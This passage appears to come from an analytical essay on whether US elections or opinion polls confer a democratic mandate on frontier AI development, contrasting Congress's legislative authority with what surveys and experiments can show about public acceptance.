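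Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, was wary of treating opposition to data centres as a national mandate, partly because some areas want the investment. Supporters of frontier development have an even weaker claim to a mandate. Hardly any national candidate campaigned for building more powerful models, and where incumbents had let development continue, voters judged them on the rest of their record.

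### Preferences, effects and power

The newly elected members of Congress do not need a mandate on AI to legislate about it. Their election gives them the power, for a fixed term, to pass the Sanders-Casar bill, a disclosure law or no AI law at all. Congress could therefore authorize frontier development even if most people told pollsters they were against it. A survey, however large, gives nobody this power, so even 80% support in a poll would not authorize development.

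Surveys are better than elections at showing what people think about one subject, because respondents don't have to accept a whole platform, but they are poor at showing why people think it. If acceptance of frontier development rose by 10 points after Congress passed a disclosure law, either the law or a year without a serious incident might have reassured people. An experiment could separate these causes by changing only what participants hear about the law. The result would be evidence about whether the law legitimizes development, but not about what legislators decided.
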